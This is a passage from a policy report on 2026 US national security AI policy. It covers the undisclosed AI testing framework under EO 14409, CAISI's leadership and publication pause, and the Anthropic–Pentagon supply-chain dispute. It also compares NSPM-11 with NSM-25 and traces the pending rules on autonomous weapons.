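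Officials decided not to publish the framework. Only participating companies would receive the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). EO 14409 makes the benchmarking and the threshold secret, but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that a White House official, when asked about this, said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The text was still unavailable on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

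Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes parts of the framework, citing people briefed on it. The framework applies only to closed models, whose developers keep control of the weights, and only to those that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. Neither of the last two conditions is clearly defined. During the 30 days, the government must store the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part in the review and encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

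Leaving out open models is a significant gap because a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. A review before release therefore matters more for an open model than for a closed one, which the developer can still change or withdraw.

### CAISI after the order

Within days of EO 14409, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a 9 June Wall Street Journal report recounted in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican senator Ted Budd objected in a letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), arguing that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the White House to let CAISI and the NSA work together and to allow publication where possible.

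The pause had at least one exception. NIST's page lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, published a week after the Journal's report. But in November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still described CAISI as a tiny division that had stopped publishing its research.

CAISI also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 the administration dropped a plan for a former Anthropic researcher to lead CAISI (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Chris Fall became director instead and resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

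The White House was meanwhile becoming more directly involved in running CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that in about April Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage it. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to work under them. The Associated Press story, which PBS News also ran as *AP sources* (2026), added that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House's involvement might improve coordination with the NSA, but it also makes it easier for political staff to influence the testing.

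### The same program or a new purpose?

Early observers disagreed about what the name change meant. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw AISI's core mission continuing, and FedScoop wrote that the institute's primary role looked more or less the same. Carvao (2025), however, argued that the government was turning from long-term risk and public accountability toward innovation, speed and competition.

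The later evidence mostly suggests that testing of American models continued. CAISI kept the existing agreements in revised form, added three companies, expanded the taskforce and still tested models before release. It also sought models without safeguards, which it would have had little reason to do if its only aim were to promote American industry.

Carvao was right that the priorities had changed. Civil rights disappeared from the list of risks, and competition with China became part of the mission. But the change looks larger than it is in CAISI's publications, because CAISI publishes detailed comparisons of Chinese models and keeps most of its work on unreleased American models private. Carvao's concern about public accountability looks stronger after June 2026, when officials restricted even the reports that CAISI had been publishing.

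### The authority for CAISI's tests

Until 5 June 2026, CAISI could cite NSM-25 as a presidential order for its work. NSPM-11 doesn't mention CAISI or the Commerce Department. The change may have made little practical difference, because NIST had already stopped relying on NSM-25. When NIST announced the agreements in May, it cited Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan.

CAISI's tests now rest mainly on those directions and on its voluntary agreements with developers. EO 14409 adds only that the Commerce Department has a right to be consulted on the new framework. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 directs the AI work of key agencies, according to the House Science Committee (2026), but Congress passed it almost three years before AISI existed. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* warned that even restoring CAISI's funding to AISI's level might not give it enough authority,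 and noted that its current responsibilities are not written into law. A commerce secretary could therefore narrow or end the testing without a new presidential order or an act of Congress.

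## What replaced NSM-25 in June 2026, and which of its directives were kept?

Trump ended NSM-25 with one sentence in section 3(f) of NSPM-11, which, in the text that the White House released, "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". NSPM-11 does not define "associated guidance", but the phrase almost certainly covers the AI Framework. Biden had ordered the framework in NSM-25, and the 2024 White House text calls it "the associated framework". Trump also ordered a new policy on the same subject, which would make little sense if the framework still applied.

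It is less clear whether Trump also repealed the guidance that NSM-25 required individual departments to write. Section 3(e) of NSPM-11 directs agency heads to update their existing policies after the new guidance comes out, which suggests that some of those policies remain in force until then.

### The reasons and the four pillars

In a fact sheet issued the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the White House complained that NSM-25 had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and "fostered dangerous single-vendor dependencies". The first complaint probably refers to the passages on bias and civil rights, though the fact sheet gives no examples. The second is hard to reconcile with NSM-25, which was meant to increase competition among suppliers. The Pentagon may still have come to rely too heavily on one supplier, but by May 2026 it had agreements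 with eight AI companies for its classified networks.

NSPM-11 has four "pillars". "Adoption" requires agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and give staff the most advanced frontier models without delay. "Adaptation" means using commercial or open-source AI from a variety of suppliers, and customizing or building systems where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. "Assurance" requires testing and protection against interference by vendors or adversaries. "Accountability" forbids using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance.

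### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using its models in lethal autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which wanted to use the models for "all lawful purposes", designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors, according to Nguyen and Horowitz's pair of essays for the Council on Foreign Relations, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm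 Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. The termination requirement covers subcontracts too, so a company cannot avoid it by selling through another contractor.

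An agency head may grant exceptions of up to a year that let the agency keep a supplier, for example for urgent operations, testing or sharing threat intelligence. The agency head must report each exception in writing to the president's science and national security advisers within 30 days. These exceptions differ from the AI Framework's waivers, which let an agency skip a safeguard.

The reach of these provisions is uncertain. A company that can switch off a model remotely clearly has the power Trump wants to remove, but one that only writes limits into its contract may not, since a contract gives it a legal claim and no technical means of stopping the military. A single refusal also might not amount to a repeated pattern. NSPM-11 omits the "any lawful use" language that Hegseth had ordered for Pentagon contracts in January. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, concluded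 that the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides what it may lawfully do. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) predicted that agencies would turn all four pillars into contract requirements, which may give companies a more precise answer.

### The two memorandums compared

| Subject | NSM-25 | NSPM-11, public text | Outcome |
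|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Revise hiring rules and speed up security clearances | Use special hiring and pay powers; begin setting up a reserve of outside experts | Kept |
| Procurement | Recommend changes for faster, more competitive purchasing | Update purchasing to bring in the newest models from several vendors | Kept |
| Computing | Consider large-scale AI when planning facilities | Write a roadmap for high-security computing and a test range | Kept |
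| Protection of developers | Find weak points in the supply chain and watch for foreign spying | Form security partnerships with willing companies | Kept |
| Governance policy | Publish the AI Framework, in line with OMB's rules | Issue a policy in line with M-25-21 where appropriate | Kept in outline |
| Research | Safety, trustworthiness, security, robustness and reliability | Reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability | Changed |
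| Allies | Study joint development and shared use of AI | Share findings on foreign AI threats | Narrowed |
| Prohibited uses | Specific list in the AI Framework | General bans on censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance | List dropped |
| High-impact AI | Minimum safeguards and a yearly inventory | Nothing | Dropped |
| Discrimination | Reduce unlawful discrimination and harmful bias | Nothing beyond general respect for rights | Dropped |
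| Whistleblowers | Make sure protections are sufficient for AI | Nothing | Dropped |
| Visas | Treat skilled AI immigration as a national security priority | Nothing | Dropped |
| International norms | Write a strategy within 120 days | Nothing | Dropped |

Trump made several of the surviving tasks more concrete. He gave officials 90 days to write the computing roadmap, which should include new high-security facilities. The partnerships with developers may include joint attack exercises, help with vetting staff and defenses against "distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Biden had focused foreign intelligence work on threats to American developers, but Trump told the intelligence agencies to study foreign AI more generally, including foreign "AI governance and policies" that threaten American security or competitiveness.

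The change in research priorities is partly a change in vocabulary. Biden defined AI safety as the means of reducing harm to individuals and society from misuse, accidents and unintended behavior. NSPM-11 doesn't use the term. It defines reliability as performing as required under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including unplanned ones. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior toward chosen objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system.

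Much of the research could qualify under either memorandum. Biden had also asked for work on robustness and reliability, and better control over a model reduces unintended behavior. But all four of Trump's properties concern whether a system serves its operators. A system for identifying suspects could have all four and still treat one ethnic group unfairly. Trump did include constitutional protections among the requirements that research should meet, which leaves some room for work on civil liberties. NSM-25 had also suggested research on detecting fake images and on how people interact with AI, topics that are harder to fit under the new headings.

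Other laws and policies cover some of what Trump dropped:

- NSM-25 only told agencies to check that whistleblower protections were sufficient for AI. The statutes behind those protections are still in force.
- Constitutional limits on discrimination still apply, though M-25-21's checks for it do not cover national security systems.
- The Pentagon must assess its major AI systems by January 2028 under the defense act for fiscal year 2026, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, explain. The assessments must address compliance with ethical principles. They partly replace the high-impact inventory, but "major" means at least 500 users a year, so a dangerous tool with a small staff could escape review.
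- Agencies keep the legal powers over visas that Biden told them to use, though without the instruction to make AI experts a priority.
- NSM-25 based its work on norms partly on the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, an international statement that the United States supported. NSPM-11 neither mentions the declaration nor withdraws from it.

### Continuity or the removal of guardrails?

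Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden, found "more continuity than change" in NSPM-11 once he set aside the White House's rhetoric. He pointed to the memorandum's emphasis on human responsibility and the chain of command, which experts from both parties have long supported. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also welcomed the memorandum. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Rocco highlighted the updated military policies and the recruitment of technical experts.

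The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, came to the opposite conclusion in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), arguing that NSPM-11 pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and gives agencies little information about how to protect them. EPIC also objected to the memorandum's references to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because the Constitution also protects noncitizens in the United States. That wording cannot take away anyone's legal rights, since Trump ordered agencies to carry out the memorandum consistently with the law, but it could influence which complaints officials take seriously.

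The table supports Horowitz on how the government acquires AI and EPIC on how it restrains its own use. The tasks on hiring, purchasing, computing and security all survived, while most of what was dropped was specific protection for people whom government AI might harm. Horowitz's comparison of accountability is also incomplete, because NSM-25 made commanders responsible for following a detailed set of rules, while NSPM-11 makes them responsible for obeying the law and a few general principles. NSM-25 was also meant to accelerate adoption, so Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) exaggerates that memorandum's emphasis on governance when it describes a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first.

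EPIC's argument depends partly on the new governance policy, which did not exist when EPIC wrote. If the drafters copied M-25-21 closely, they would restore minimum safeguards for high-impact AI. They would probably not restore the AI Framework's prohibitions, since M-25-21 sets conditions on risky uses instead of banning them. Biden required the AI Framework to be public, but Trump did not require that of its replacement.

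NSPM-11 changed testing less than some accounts suggest. NSM-25 had AISI test for dangers to the public and expressly left each agency to judge whether a model suited its own national security work. NSPM-11 builds on the agencies' role by ordering standardized methods and a test range, while CAISI's tests continue under other authority. Nguyen wrote that Biden had sent frontier models to NIST for testing and that Trump was bringing the work into the national security agencies, but NSM-25 had already given those agencies part of it.

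Horowitz argued that a system of accountability works only if officials respect the limits on their power, and he doubted that people would trust this White House to do so.

### What was due by September and October

NSPM-11 has 11 dated tasks, compared with 30 in NSM-25. Four were due on 3 September 2026: the update of Directive 3000.09, the governance policy, a classified annex and the computing roadmap. The other seven, due on 3 October, included the procurement updates, standardized testing methods, a training curriculum and the first steps toward the reserve of outside experts.

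There is no public sign that the Pentagon had issued a new Directive 3000.09 by early December, three months after the deadline. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for revising the definitions without starting again. Hegseth reorganized the military's drone programs without waiting for new rules. On 30 September he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set deadlines for choosing its commander and creating career fields in robotics.

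It is harder to tell whether officials completed the other tasks. The annex is classified, and NSPM-11 doesn't require agencies to publish their procurement reviews. The White House had to review the testing methods before any publication, so officials could have met the deadline without releasing anything. They only had to "initiate efforts to establish" the expert reserve, and a few meetings might satisfy that requirement.

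Trump assigned the governance policy jointly to OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, then reorganized the committee a week later. Edwards (2026) reported in *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* that National Security Presidential Memorandum 12 (NSPM-12) re-established the committee and named the NSA's director as national manager for the security of national security systems. It also rescinded two older directives, National Security Directive 42 and Biden's NSM-8. The committee had a new mandate but less than three months to write the AI policy.

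### The rules in the meantime

Trump repealed NSM-25 immediately but gave officials 90 days to replace its governance rules. From 5 June, national security agencies therefore had no common list of forbidden AI uses or minimum safeguards for high-impact AI. Until the new policy takes effect, they must rely on existing law, their own internal rules and the general requirements of NSPM-11, which include "rigorous" testing. OMB had avoided a similar gap in April 2025 by issuing M-25-21 when it withdrew M-24-10.

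Weapons have more detailed rules in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the version of Directive 3000.09 that took effect on 25 January 2023. It still applies unless the Pentagon has replaced it without announcement. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Horowitz, presenting this version to reporters for the Pentagon, said it bans no particular weapon. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials normally review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive the reviews for an urgent military need.

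"Appropriate" judgment does not require a person to approve each attack. Basumallik and colleagues cite the example of a human who assesses the surroundings and deploys a weapon, which then operates autonomously. The Pentagon was less precise in a statement to NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". Readers could easily take that to mean more human control than the directive requires.

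A week after Trump ordered the update, Senator Ruben Gallego warned Hegseth that a rapid revision could endanger American troops and allies. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing, sped up deployment or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

Congress has made it harder to change the directive in secret, though it has not barred changes by law. Earlier defense acts require the Pentagon to brief the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive and to report annually on lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. The act for fiscal year 2026 also requires it to notify the committees within 30 days of any waiver, according to Basumallik and colleagues.

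Lawmakers proposed stronger rules in the fiscal year 2027 defense bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would require ways for people to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, records of how systems select targets, and a database of failures and near misses. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft would also forbid using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This would write into law a restriction similar to one that disappeared with the AI Framework. The House committee's version is less detailed and would give the Pentagon a year to revise its policy. But it would extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, which an analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called a "big change".

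The House passed its defense bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In the Senate, a motion to move toward debate failed on 14 July, with 50 votes in favor and 46 against (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*). The bill had probably not become law by the end of November. The Senate draft would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, and the Pentagon's memo of 30 November still allowed that Congress might not pass the legislation needed for one.
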